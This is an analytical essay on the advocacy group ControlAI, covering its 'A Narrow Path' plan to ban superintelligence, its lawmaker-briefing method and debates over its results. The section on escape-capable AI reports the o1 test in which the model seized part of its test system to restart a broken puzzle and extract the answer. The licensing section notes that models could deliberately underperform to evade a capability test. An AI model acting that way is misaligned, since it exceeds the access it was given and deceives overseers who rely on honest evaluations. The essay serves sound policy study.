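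That omission is harder to defend under Leahy and Alfour's own October 2023 rule against hiding one's beliefs. A legislator could have signed the 2024 statement without learning that the people behind it mainly feared human extinction, though a quick search for Miotti's name would have revealed this. Alfour came close to conceding the point in his 2026 post, where he criticised groups that raise awareness of AI without mentioning extinction because it is easier. He wrote that ControlAI had faced the same temptation, including in the deepfake campaign, one of several short campaigns it ran to get its funding started.

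## A Narrow Path: the policy plan of October 2024

ControlAI returned to the subject of extinction risk in October 2024, four months after its deepfake campaign ended. Early that month it published *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. At the end of the month, Miotti and four people who had worked at Conjecture published *The Compendium*, which explains why they thought drastic action was necessary. Both texts openly discuss extinction, which the deepfake campaign page never mentioned.

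### The argument for stopping

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, in *The Compendium*, wanted to set out their whole view of the AI race in one place, though they acknowledged that most of the points were familiar. Their co-authors were Chris Scammell, Miotti and Adam Shimi, who had run Conjecture's incubator, Refine. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers grow modern AI by training it and do not write it line by line, so nobody understands well how it works inside.
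2. Machines will eventually do any intellectual task that people can, including AI research. Once they do that research, they will quickly produce AI far beyond human ability.
3. Nobody knows how to keep control of AI that can outsmart humanity, so people would lose control and probably die.
4. The companies in the race are "ideologically motivated", in the words of Leahy and colleagues, and will not stop by themselves. Big technology companies back them, and governments are joining in.

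The argument depends heavily on the word "quickly" in the second step. If automated research ran short of computing power or had to wait for slow experiments, people would have more time to learn how to control each new system. The fourth step repeats what Conjecture's executives wrote in June 2023, and it explains why the authors wanted laws and had little interest in better company policies.

*A Narrow Path* explains more definitely than *The Compendium* how its advice would help, but that advice is for governments, while *The Compendium* advises its readers. *The Compendium* had a section explaining how civic action, communication and coordination would together prevent extinction, but it was cut at the last minute.

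### Three phases and a 20-year target

The plan assumes that the risk of extinction is real and asks what response would be enough to deal with it. It has three phases:

- **Phase 0, Safety:** countries immediately adopt laws and set up institutions that prevent the development of AI nobody can control.
- **Phase 1, Stability:** international institutions keep those measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states or a rogue developer.
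- **Phase 2, Flourishing:** scientists lay the foundations for "transformative AI", which could automate much of the economy but would remain a tool under human control.

Miotti explained the choice of 20 years in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview published on 25 October. He and his co-authors expected superintelligence within three to 15 years if nobody intervened, so a 20-year ban would outlast even their longest estimate. The lower figure came from Sam Altman's public forecast. The higher one allowed for the possibility that bigger models would stop bringing large gains but better methods would still do so.

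He called the 20-year figure a "forcing function" because a definite period let him check whether the proposed measures, taken together, would hold for that long. He also thought governments would need most of that time to set up new institutions and reach agreement. Some people he knew considered 20 years too short.

The bar would not end automatically after 20 years. The interviewer, Gus Docker, suggested that in principle it should last as long as it takes to understand and align such systems, and Miotti agreed. Phase 2 could begin only once the safeguards were working and the international system was stable. Its aim is transformative AI, "not super intelligence", so the plan has no clear procedure for ever permitting superintelligence.

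The main scientific condition is what Miotti called a science of intelligence. Developers can currently predict that a model trained with ten times the compute will be better, but not at what point it will write code as well as a professional or become good at persuading people. Miotti compared this to studying heat before the thermometer existed. With a reliable measure, governments could find the level at which AI becomes able to overpower people, subtract a safety margin, as engineers do, and stop there. He also wanted developers to specify what a system must never do and prove mathematically that it won't. Engineers already do this for parts of some military helicopter and nuclear software, although he admitted that such proofs are costly and slow.

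Docker objected that inventors usually build something before they understand it, as they did with the steam engine. Miotti replied that people can learn from one exploding factory, but not from an accident that kills everyone. He pointed out that the makers of the atomic bomb could at least calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere, because they had a theory. He also said that some nuclear tests had exceeded expectations by several orders of magnitude, which is a large exaggeration. In the best-known case, the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted. But the example still supports his point that people can make dangerous mistakes even with a good theory.

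### Banning something nobody can measure

Under Phase 0's six policies, countries would ban superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, and AI that can escape its environment. They would also license the most powerful models, sign a treaty with common rules, and require developers to justify a system's safety.

The plan's purpose is to ban superintelligence, but the ban would be difficult to enforce by itself. In the interview Miotti described superintelligence both as AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks and as AI smarter than most humans combined, which are very different levels. A regulator could not measure when a model had reached either level, for the reasons Miotti gave when he called for a science of intelligence. The law would clearly apply to a company that announced it was building superintelligence, but it might not apply if the company called the same system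 an assistant.

The other policies are meant to solve this problem by prohibiting things an inspector could look for sooner. They would also cover dangerous systems that use too little compute to exceed a compute cap.

### Found systems

Miotti regarded the ban on AI improving AI as necessary for all the other limits to work. If a model can make itself or its successor more capable, earlier assessments of its abilities soon become useless. If this happens at machine speed, people can't follow the changes, let alone approve them.

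But nearly all software development now involves software that helps to write other software. To avoid banning all of it, the plan introduces the term "found systems" for programs that a computer finds by mathematical optimisation. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's output, which produces a program that no person wrote. The term covers ChatGPT but not a spreadsheet. The ban applies only where a found system plays a major part in developing another found system or in improving itself.

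| Case | What does the improving | What it improves | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 does considerable work on GPT-5 | Found system | Found system | Forbidden |
| A language model trains itself by adjusting its own parameters | Found system | Found system | Forbidden |
| An AI model helps Nvidia design a chip | Found system | Hardware | Allowed |
| Researchers improve a model by their own work | People | Found system | Allowed |
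| Handwritten code speeds up other handwritten code | Ordinary software | Ordinary software | Allowed |
| An AI coding assistant corrects typos in a developer's code | Found system | Possibly a found system, but only trivially | Allowed |

The chip case shows how narrow the ban is. A better chip may speed up the training of every later model, yet Miotti said the policy doesn't cover it, because a chip is not a found system. The GPT-5 case is forbidden because both models are found systems and the older one contributes a great deal. The definition of a found system doesn't settle the typo case, because the assistant is a found system and the code it corrects may well be for training another. The correction is allowed only because its contribution is trivial, so someone has to judge how much help is too much.

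Docker asked about a researcher at OpenAI who uses a language model to write code that improves the company's systems. Miotti called the question "quite interesting" and said there would always be edge cases. He said companies should have protocols against full self-improvement and teach their staff that it is dangerous, and the courts could settle the remaining cases. But such use of language models was not unusual even in 2024. Miotti himself said that Anthropic and OpenAI were using their current models to speed up the engineers who built the next ones.

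A reader made a similar objection when ControlAI posted *A Narrow Path* on LessWrong. The reader thought this ban would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful, and would add little protection to the rest of the plan. For example, a researcher might ask a model for a short program that tries out different training settings. The reader would have called that trivial, but it does improve the next model. Many programmers also edit functions drafted by an assistant that they could have written themselves more slowly, and it is unclear how much time the assistant would have to save before its help became "major". AI companies would have strong reason to push for a lenient threshold. The reader preferred a plan that burdened developers less and kept the other safety conditions.

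Miotti responded by asking whether the ban still seemed too onerous given the definition of found systems. He said it covered "a very small subset of all AI activities" and left most harmless software alone. That is a good answer to anyone worried about ordinary software firms, but it answers the reader less well, because the small subset includes the daily work of the companies the plan most needs to restrain. Those companies would have to give up a useful tool or argue about every use of it. The distinction between found and written programs is sensible, but it doesn't separate major from minor help, which is what most of the disputes would be about.

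### AI that can leave its environment

The next ban covers AI that can break out of the physical or virtual environment its developer keeps it in. Miotti compared such a system to a prisoner who can open his own cell, which makes every other prison rule pointless.

Miotti had expected this to become a practical problem soon, but not as soon as September 2024, when OpenAI described a test of its o1 model. The testers gave o1 a broken computer security puzzle that had no ordinary solution. The model gained control of part of the surrounding system, started a new copy of the puzzle there and got the answer from that copy, all without leaving the server. Miotti admitted that people would disagree about whether this was an escape, and concluded that independent inspectors, not the company, should decide such cases.

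Under the plan, a company must not set out to develop a model that can escape, and must show that its model can't. If it discovers that the model can, it must remove or contain that ability, and if it can do neither, the model "shouldn't be around". Docker wondered whether such a law was needed, since no company wants to lose control of its own product. He gave the example of a hedge fund whose trading model exceeds its limits and gets the fund into legal trouble. Miotti answered that giving a model more access is also profitable, because a model that can use all of a firm's systems solves more of its problems. A firm under competitive pressure will therefore tend to grant more access than is safe. He saw a strong case for legal liability, but did not think incentives alone would be enough.

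A model's ability to escape depends on its environment as well as its own capabilities. The same system might easily escape a badly configured test server but not a secure one. A developer could therefore comply by improving its security. That would be useful, but a thief who copied the model could run it without those protections.

### Justifying safety in advance

Developers would also have to show what a system can't do before they release it. Miotti called AI "unbounded" if its developer can't predict the limits of its abilities. He said an engineer can calculate how many cars a bridge will carry before building it, whereas AI developers were still finding new abilities in their models a year after release.

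Narrow systems would pass fairly easily. A program that looks for cancer in scans was trained only on medical images and cannot run code, so its developer can be confident that it won't hack a bank. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is far better than people at that task but does nothing else.

Docker suggested that "unbounded" meant "general". Miotti disagreed because he thought a general system could be bounded, although nobody had done so. The developer would only need to rule out particular dangerous or illegal abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than predict everything. It might do this by examining the model's inner workings, or by guaranteeing that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not derived any independently.

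No developer of a large chatbot could have given that guarantee in 2024. They train their models on a large part of the public internet, which includes a lot of chemistry, and they can't fully inspect what a model has learned. A strict reading of this requirement would have kept all general-purpose chatbots off the market until the science improved, even weak ones that threaten nobody. A lenient regulator might accept a series of failed attempts to get dangerous answers out of the model, but that is close to the testing that ControlAI had rejected in RSPs. The plan lets developers choose their method, so the rule's strictness depends mostly on what the regulator accepts as proof.

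### Licences, thresholds and data centres

The licensing system limits how generally capable a model can be. Nobody can measure that directly, so the plan uses training compute as an approximation. The clearest figure comes from ControlAI's later brief for the US, which describes three tiers of licence and requires a training licence above 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk at the same threshold. It is ten times the ceiling in the 2023 treaty, which would have banned models above its limit outside MAGIC instead of requiring a licence. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would have needed a licence but would not automatically have been illegal.

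Like the 2023 ceiling, this threshold would weaken as methods improved. If efficiency doubled every year, a developer using just under 10²⁵ FLOP could after 20 years do what originally took about 10³¹. Miotti knew that compute was only a proxy. He pointed out that researchers had obtained large gains by changing the balance between a model's size and its training data, and that o1 improved its answers by using more compute after training, which a training threshold doesn't cover.

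The plan therefore adds a test that compares AI with people. Examiners would give an AI the same tasks as remote workers, and if it outperformed them, the law would treat it as having crossed the compute threshold. The test measures something people care about, but it can be run only once the model exists, and a model could evade it by deliberately doing badly. The test is also hard to reconcile with Miotti's prediction that the vast majority of labour would be automated without superintelligence. A general system good enough to replace most office workers would trigger it, so that future would depend either on many narrow systems or on a regulator willing to license the general ones.

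The plan also limits the total computing power of each data centre, in order to control the "breakout time", a term from nuclear policy for how long a country would need to build a weapon once it decided to break the rules. For AI, this is the compute a training run requires divided by the speed available, and it is how long inspectors would have to discover an illegal run. If, for illustration, the law capped a data centre at 10¹⁸ operations per second, an illegal run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 10⁹ seconds, or nearly 32 years, while a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 116 days.

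Docker asked what would happen if somebody secretly spread a training run over 100 data centres. In the example, perfect coordination would cut the time from 32 years to 116 days. Miotti replied that chips in distant places exchange data slowly, which makes such training inefficient. If the network ran at only a tenth of its theoretical speed, the run would take a little over three years, still far less than 32. So the limit on each site helps only if governments also know who controls the sites and how they are being used together.

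### Verification and rival states

Miotti thought governments could begin with old methods, such as inspecting large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so the supply is easier to follow. Later, chips might carry a mechanism that checks whether a training run has a valid licence and how much compute it has used. Yoshua Bengio and others were working on this, but Miotti described only proposals and prototypes. He argued that governments should first agree on the rules and not wait for perfect technology.

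Phase 1 would put this under an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Countries would also monitor one another, and those that broke the rules would face sanctions. Developers could no longer release the most powerful models for anyone to download. Miotti responded to the objection that this amounts to authoritarian control by saying that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard either, and few people call that tyranny. He also argued that restricting dangerous AI early would protect privacy, because once it was in every home, governments could prevent a disaster only by watching everyone.

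Docker doubted that the US and China would agree to such a system, because international law is weakly enforced. Miotti cited the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and bans on human cloning as precedents, but their record is mixed. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 despite years of dealings with the IAEA, the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention, and the US Congress has never passed a law against human cloning. Still, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could have built them, so an imperfect agreement may be much better than none.

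His other argument was that the alternative to cooperation is war. If superintelligence would kill everyone, a country that can't persuade its rival to stop will have to force it, and forcing a nuclear power could lead to nuclear war. This gives governments a strong reason to negotiate only if they share his estimate of the danger. A government that thinks superintelligence would be controllable, or is a long way off, might prefer to keep racing to build it.

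The plan also offers countries a share of the benefits. An international laboratory called GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development) would do more advanced work than private companies could, and members would receive whatever it had shown to be safe. Docker asked why Nigeria, for example, should expect to get anything, when a system that helps design medicines might also help design a pathogen. Miotti conceded that misuse would remain a problem and that GUARD might have to give some results only to governments. A poor country would therefore give up a possible advantage now in return for a promise whose value others would decide later.

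At a June 2025 hackathon on the plan, entrant Gideon Daniel Giftson T examined all six policies. According to Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, the entry found vague definitions, unfair licensing, technically unsound rules on capabilities and too little incentive for states to sign the treaty. A reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and credited it with spotting the weak incentives and the problem of models that hide their abilities, but one hackathon entry is not strong evidence. The entry proposed a harsher remedy, a moratorium on all general AI until people could analyse it properly. The entrant admitted that even this would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

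ControlAI has since put more emphasis on countries acting together. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* recommends a global prohibition through "conditional agreements", so that no country restricts itself while others carry on. This addresses the fear of falling behind better than Phase 0, which calls for countries to act immediately, but it may leave every country waiting for the others.

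### What changed from the 2023 proposals

A Narrow Path kept almost all of the 2023 programme's structure. It still combined national limits with a treaty, an inspectorate and a single international laboratory, now called GUARD but essentially the same as the earlier MAGIC. It also still put the burden of proof on developers, who were expected to show that their systems were safe.

The 2023 treaty let an international agency lift the moratorium on superintelligence if it had compelling evidence that it could proceed safely. The biggest change in A Narrow Path is that it has no comparable provision for GUARD, whose task is to build transformative AI that stays below superintelligence. Miotti also argued in the interview that no machine could satisfy everyone, even a superintelligence that people controlled, because some people want to be the best at something and some want others to suffer.

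The bans on AI improving AI and on AI that can escape are stricter than the 2023 compute cap because they apply to models of any size, but the rules on human-level AI became looser. The 2023 treaty would have prohibited AGI by name. The 2024 plan would require a license for systems that outperform remote workers and would prohibit superintelligence outright. This change makes the plan easier to defend to people who want the economic benefits of AI, but it also brings the permitted systems closer to the danger. Miotti himself said that AI as generally capable as a human would already be in "the danger territory", because it could do AI research.

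## From several campaigns to one demand, 2024 to 2025

After publishing *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI took its warning about superintelligence directly to politicians, and it dates its first systematic briefings of UK lawmakers to November 2024. In March 2025 it published the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), which turned those briefings into a method that people in other countries could copy. By then the group was focused on superintelligence but had not settled on a single public demand. It asked British lawmakers to support "binding regulation" and did not make a ban its headline demand until October 2025.

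### Why the group narrowed

Alfour, who calls himself the originator of the DIP, gave the fullest explanation in February 2026, in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*. The short campaigns on the Bletchley summit, the AI Act and deepfakes had helped get funding started, and ControlAI then raised enough money to work on superintelligence for the long term. At first it used what Alfour calls traditional methods, but these gave no clear results, and he found it hard to tell how much ControlAI had contributed to events. He was describing the start of the longer campaign, but the same doubt applies to the earlier ones, for which ControlAI claims clear victories. With briefings, outsiders can at least count the lawmakers who sign a public statement.

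He had also concluded that the main obstacle was ignorance rather than disbelief. He divides the work into four stages: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. In his view, most AI policy organisations treat persuasion as the hard part, so they worry about respectability and the Overton window (the range of ideas a politician can support without seeming extreme). Before the DIP began, experts had warned ControlAI that extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation were too far outside that window, and some recommended focusing on "current issues" instead. Alfour doesn't name these experts, so readers can't check what they advised.

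He found that lawmakers needed so little persuading that the group more or less skips that step. Like everyone else, they want to stay alive, and most of those he met had never heard of AGI or the risk of extinction. As evidence, he most often shows them the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, although he admits that it is getting old and that the people involved have been less explicit since. Miotti likewise said in The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* that most lawmakers still had not heard about superintelligence and its dangers.

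If they are right, a good number of lawmakers should change their position after a single meeting, and many did. In the first three months, more than a third of those briefed gave public support. By May 2026 the rate was about 48.5% among lawmakers who had not already signed, according to an EA Forum post by a user called lgonza and a co-author, who got their data from ControlAI. Those rates are high for one conversation, but people who accept a meeting about AI are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, and about half of them still didn't sign. Alfour's own totals, 112 supporters and more than 150 lawmakers briefed, give a higher rate only because some supporters signed without a meeting.

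One reader of his post doubted that information was enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky had published a book about extinction from AI some months earlier, and many important people seemed to have read it. The reader thought things would already look very different if the book had persuaded most of them.

Miotti fears that a coalition broad enough to ban superintelligence might include people who oppose technology in general and would go on to ban other things. He would consider that a bad outcome, though better than extinction, and says the risk is one of many reasons ControlAI keeps its message on superintelligence.

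### The plan step by step

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform "every relevant person in the democratic process" and convince them to take a stance. That includes ministers, civil servants, journalists and civil society groups as well as lawmakers.

ControlAI had done most of the drafting before it published the plan. *A Narrow Path* supplied the general measures, and shorter briefs described measures that particular countries could adopt immediately. The plan describes superintelligence as more intelligent than all of humanity combined, a much higher threshold than the human-level test in the Sanders and Casar bill.

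ControlAI first contacts lawmakers by cold email, then briefs them in person. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes her work as a policy adviser for the group between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the lawmakers she briefed were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Two members of the group's staff led most of the meetings. She also held eight meetings with only parliamentary staff.

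ControlAI's *How to Help* tells other organisations how to do the same work. They find the officials responsible for AI, contact them, explain the risk and offer them the policy brief. An organisation that has contacted more than five officials can ask ControlAI for advice. Individuals can use a form to email their MP. By lgonza's count, British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by May 2026, and these had brought in perhaps five to ten supporters. That is at least 1,000 emails for each signature, compared with roughly two meetings for each signature, but the emails took ControlAI very little staff time.

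Finally, ControlAI asks lawmakers to take a public position by signing a short campaign statement. It then encourages those who sign to speak out and to act in parliament. The signatures have to be public because ControlAI uses them to persuade other lawmakers to sign. Miotti says that in Canada, Germany and the US the group could start by telling politicians that dozens of UK lawmakers from several parties already recognised the risk.

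### The case against other plans

ControlAI explained its choices in *Designing the DIP*, mostly by criticising what others in AI safety were doing. It argued that a good plan should address the whole problem, be open about its aims, improve as it gains people and money, and work through democratic institutions.

ControlAI's example of a partial plan is METR's. METR develops tests for dangerous behaviour, improves them, and shares the results with a company or a government, which may then ignore them. ControlAI objects that detection is useless unless somebody acts on it, and that METR leaves that part to others. The objection is fair, but ControlAI judges its own plan by the outcome if it succeeds, in which countries have banned superintelligence and signed an agreement to enforce the ban. The DIP also leaves the last step to others, the lawmakers who must pass the law. Its advantage over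 METR's plan is that it specifies the law they should pass.

ControlAI's complaint about secrecy is that people who feared extinction spent a decade playing down the risk in public. One of its examples is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 technical paper whose authors included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. ControlAI says the paper never mentions extinction risk. It's a poor example, because the paper is open about its narrower subject. Its introduction refers to the extreme scenario of superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, and argues that researchers can usefully study accidents without invoking it.

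ControlAI's sharpest criticism is of Open Philanthropy, then the largest donor in effective altruism. ControlAI accuses it of placing trusted people in powerful positions instead of informing the public. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, and it gave over $80 million to a Washington think tank whose fellows took jobs in the Biden administration. ControlAI also claims that Karnofsky and the FTX Future Fund helped found Anthropic, whose president is Karnofsky's wife, but the fund launched in 2022, a year after Anthropic. Paying for advisers in government is common in Washington, and elected officials still decide whether to listen to them. The criticism is stronger when applied to AI companies, because the public had no say in which ones such donors helped. Miotti's own 2023 proposal would have given a single laboratory a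 monopoly on the most advanced AI, though under the control of governments.

The claim that the plan scales is easier to test. Trusted insiders compete for a limited number of jobs, whereas ControlAI expects every public supporter to make the next one easier to recruit. If ControlAI is right, the number of supporters should rise faster and faster.

### Who has signed

Nearly all the figures come from ControlAI, but the names are public. They include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI; Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary; the bishops of Oxford and Hereford; and MPs ranging from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Sir Desmond Swayne on the Conservative right. ControlAI (2025) announced Lord Goldsmith as the 90th supporter on 11 November, less than a week after announcing 85. The latest figure is from Ahmed's (2026) Fortune column, *Should AI be formally recognized as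 a national and global security threat?*

| Date | UK supporters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | over 20 | ControlAI |
| Early November 2025 | 85 | ControlAI |
| 11 December 2025 | over 100 | The Epoch Times |
| Late February 2026 | 112 | *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | lgonza |
| 30 July 2026 | more than 125 | Ahmed |

Growth in the number of supporters has slowed, although Alfour wrote in February 2026 that things would "only snowball from here". The number rose by at least 15 in the five weeks before 11 December, but then by only 13 in the ten weeks or so to 5 May, and "more than 125" in July suggests little growth after that. ControlAI may have chosen to slow down, since Alfour also said that it was moving from informing lawmakers to getting them to act. It may equally have already signed up most of the people who were easy to convince. Some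 supporters in the Scottish and Welsh parliaments may also have lost or given up their seats in the elections held two days after the May count.

Of the 125 supporters in May, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. That makes about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons. The deepfake campaign had won the support of 41 MPs in about half a year. Deepfakes were a much easier subject because most people already knew about them and disliked them. Winning similar support on extinction risk is therefore an achievement. It also suggests that many MPs will sign a statement against some danger from AI if a campaigner asks them properly.

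lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, among them Friends of the Earth's Big Ask for a climate law, the People's Pledge for an EU referendum and Zero Hour's campaign for a climate and nature bill. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They disclosed all of this. They put ControlAI's rate at about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 for each of its roughly three UK advisers, and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient campaigns in the group. But that rate mixes MPs with peers and members of the devolved legislatures, whereas the People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in a year. Counting only MPs, ControlAI recruited about 35 a year, the same as Zero Hour, which won 192 in five and a half years with one or two parliamentary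 staff. The authors also say that ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts, though more than 60 legislators had endorsed its deepfake campaign months earlier, including McDonnell, who signed both statements. They are right that ControlAI's subject was newer to politicians than the others' were, and they acknowledge that signatures are not policy: the Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act, and ControlAI has no law to its credit yet.

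### What a supporter has endorsed

The British campaign statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and public services, with superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security". It then calls on the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made this promise in its 2024 manifesto, which committed it to binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models.

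The German statement, which came later, is much stronger.

| | UK statement | German statement |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Experts and company heads have called reducing the risk a global priority | The same kinds of people have warned that the risk is "on par with nuclear war" |
| Superintelligence | Would compromise national and global security | Can compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability |
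| Demand | Binding national regulation of the most powerful AI | An international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI" |

The German version overstates the 2023 declaration it relies on. That declaration put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, but did not claim that the risks were equal. The text also seems hastily adapted. On its German page, ControlAI wrote that "Canada should negotiate" the international regime, and invited members of the House of Lords to sign. The page lists one supporter, Matthias David Mieves.

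A British supporter has therefore agreed that superintelligence would be a threat to security and that the UK should have binding rules. Strictly, the sentence about extinction only reports what others have said, but few politicians would sign it if they thought the warning was nonsense. ControlAI's description of Lord Goldsmith as "acknowledging the extinction threat" is therefore a reasonable reading. The supporter has not endorsed a ban, a treaty, a compute limit, a licensing system or ControlAI's draft bill, which it offers separately to any parliamentarian who wants to champion it. Labour, the governing party, had already promised regulation, so its MPs could sign the statement without departing from party policy.

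The wording leaves a lot of room for different aims. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP prominent in the campaign, told Ahmed that success for her would be serious investment in Britain's own AI industry, formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and "guardrails" against it. She also wants global regulation. These aims are compatible with a ban but don't include one. ControlAI's supporters probably include some people who want a ban and others who want only the rules in the manifesto.

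This matters most when ControlAI quotes its British numbers abroad. If Canadian or German politicians hear that more than 100 UK lawmakers support the campaign, and then receive a statement in favour of prohibition, they could easily assume that the UK lawmakers had signed the same statement.

### From "regulation" to "prohibit"

In 2025 ControlAI changed the place of a ban in its public message, but the idea was older. Conjecture's executives had called for a ban in 2023, and it was already the first item on the DIP's list of policies in March 2025. *How to Help* told British volunteers to make the case for "targeted regulation" and then hand over the policy brief. The version for other countries also referred to "the need for regulation". Volunteers could have followed either set of instructions without using the word "ban", although it was in the brief.

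ControlAI's main demand became a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. On the 22nd, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for such a ban. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. That same month, Miotti published an article in TIME titled "We Need a Global Movement to Prohibit Superintelligent AI".

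The rest of the group's material took longer to change. In November ControlAI was still announcing support for "binding regulation on the most powerful AIs". A later version of its website has a tool for people to ask their MP to support "legislation prohibiting" the development of superintelligence. The same page mentions an amendment that MPs tabled in March 2026, so that version dates from that month or later. In May, lgonza described the Canadian campaign for a prohibition as new. The British statement kept its old wording until at least May, and changing it would have meant asking more than 100 people to sign again.

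The two October 2025 calls for a prohibition may also differ in how long it would last. The institute wanted it to continue until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. Miotti has since said that he and his colleagues are unsure whether humanity should eventually look for a safe way to build it, but that an enforced global ban would have to come first. His position is more open than *A Narrow Path* and closer to the 2023 treaty.

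ControlAI may have begun by asking for regulation in Britain because the government had already promised it and a supporter could hold ministers to that promise. Alfour told one commenter that he wanted a sequence of public political actions "of increasing difficulty and importance", which fits a mild first request followed by a harder one. But he tells other organisations to put off this kind of political judgement until all politicians know about the risk. ControlAI spoke plainly about extinction from the start of the briefings, as he recommends, but was more cautious about the remedy it asked British lawmakers to sign up to.

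### The argument over the method

The spectre in Alfour's title is what he sees as the habit of finding respectable reasons not to tell politicians about the risk of extinction. A rich person who worries about AI can invest in Anthropic, an engineer can join a safety team or a testing organisation, and a policy expert can join a think tank that avoids the subject. Each choice is defensible by itself, but he argues that together they left the public and politicians ten years behind the companies. He cited ControlAI's 112 supporters as proof that telling politicians directly works.

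Several people replied that *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* proved much less than it claimed. The most persistent critic counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters and looked up five of those MPs at random. One, Ben Lake, had made a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing on AI or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and the climate impact of data centres. An unrelated motion on AI from early February had attracted 33 MPs, so 35 did not seem remarkable. Alfour had also mentioned two House of Lords debates in January 2026, on extinction risk and on a possible moratorium, but the critic pointed out that the Lords have little power and debate several subjects every working day.

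The test was sensible, even though five is a tiny sample and an MP may care about something without posting about it. If the briefings had changed what these politicians thought was important, some of them should have talked about it without ControlAI's help. lgonza and the co-author later credited the briefings with 20 public statements about extinction risk from superintelligence, so some supporters had done more than sign, though most apparently had not.

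The critic also thought that smaller steps might achieve more, such as a bigger budget for the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), better tests, and research on catching AI systems that misbehave. Lake, one of Alfour's supporters, had relied heavily in his speech to parliament on experiments in which Apollo, one of the testing organisations, found worrying behaviour in AI models, though Alfour dismisses such work as a distraction in his post. Another commenter argued that politicians would be much harder to convince if researchers had not already tried to make AI safe and shown where their methods failed.

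Alfour answered that his article was not an impact report. He meant it to show that the experts had been wrong about what politicians would listen to, and that whole organisations had avoided the subject of extinction. He also argued that anyone who works in AI policy and believes AI may kill everyone has a moral duty to make that clear, whatever the results, and he criticised the AI Security Institute for leaving extinction out of its report on AI trends. He told the critic that he had misread the piece and was "triggered", which did little to answer the point about evidence.

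Alfour is right that British politicians were willing to discuss extinction and put their names to a text that mentions it. The head of CeSIA, a French group that does similar work, said he was impressed. But Alfour gives no evidence about what other approaches achieved to support his larger claim that they "don't work". The signatures also don't show how politicians would have responded to a proposed ban, because the British statement didn't ask for one.

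Another commenter distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. The commenter argued that information might be enough to get a politician to sign a statement, but that to pass such a law, a politician has to believe the argument strongly enough to take on people who will fight back. Alfour replied that such laws had not yet been passed, and asked for a definition of "real" that would be more useful for designing the next steps.

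The AI industry and its supporters, who would fight back, already have better access to ministers than ControlAI does. From official disclosures for late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with them and about one with ControlAI. They caution that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and the companies on ministers. But ministers promised the regulation in the British statement, and a government with a majority can usually decline to introduce it, however many backbenchers and peers have signed.

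## Who runs and funds ControlAI

ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025. Miotti and colleagues gave that figure in their April 2026 proposal for a $50 million yearly budget, as evidence of how much a bigger group could do. They didn't say who funds ControlAI now.

### The people in charge

Miotti is the founder and chief executive. Leahy became US director in March 2026 and, according to Miotti, works from Washington. ControlAI's team list names Mathias Bonde as head of advocacy, Sophie Toura as operations lead and Leticia García Martínez, who wrote the account of briefing more than 70 lawmakers, as senior policy adviser for the UK. Max Hernandez-Zapata advises on US policy, and Samuel Buteau is the programme officer for Canada. Adam Shimi, who ran Conjecture's incubator, and Tolga Bilge, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, are policy researchers. The list has nine names and probably predates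 Leahy's move, since he isn't on it. Some of these people may therefore have changed jobs.

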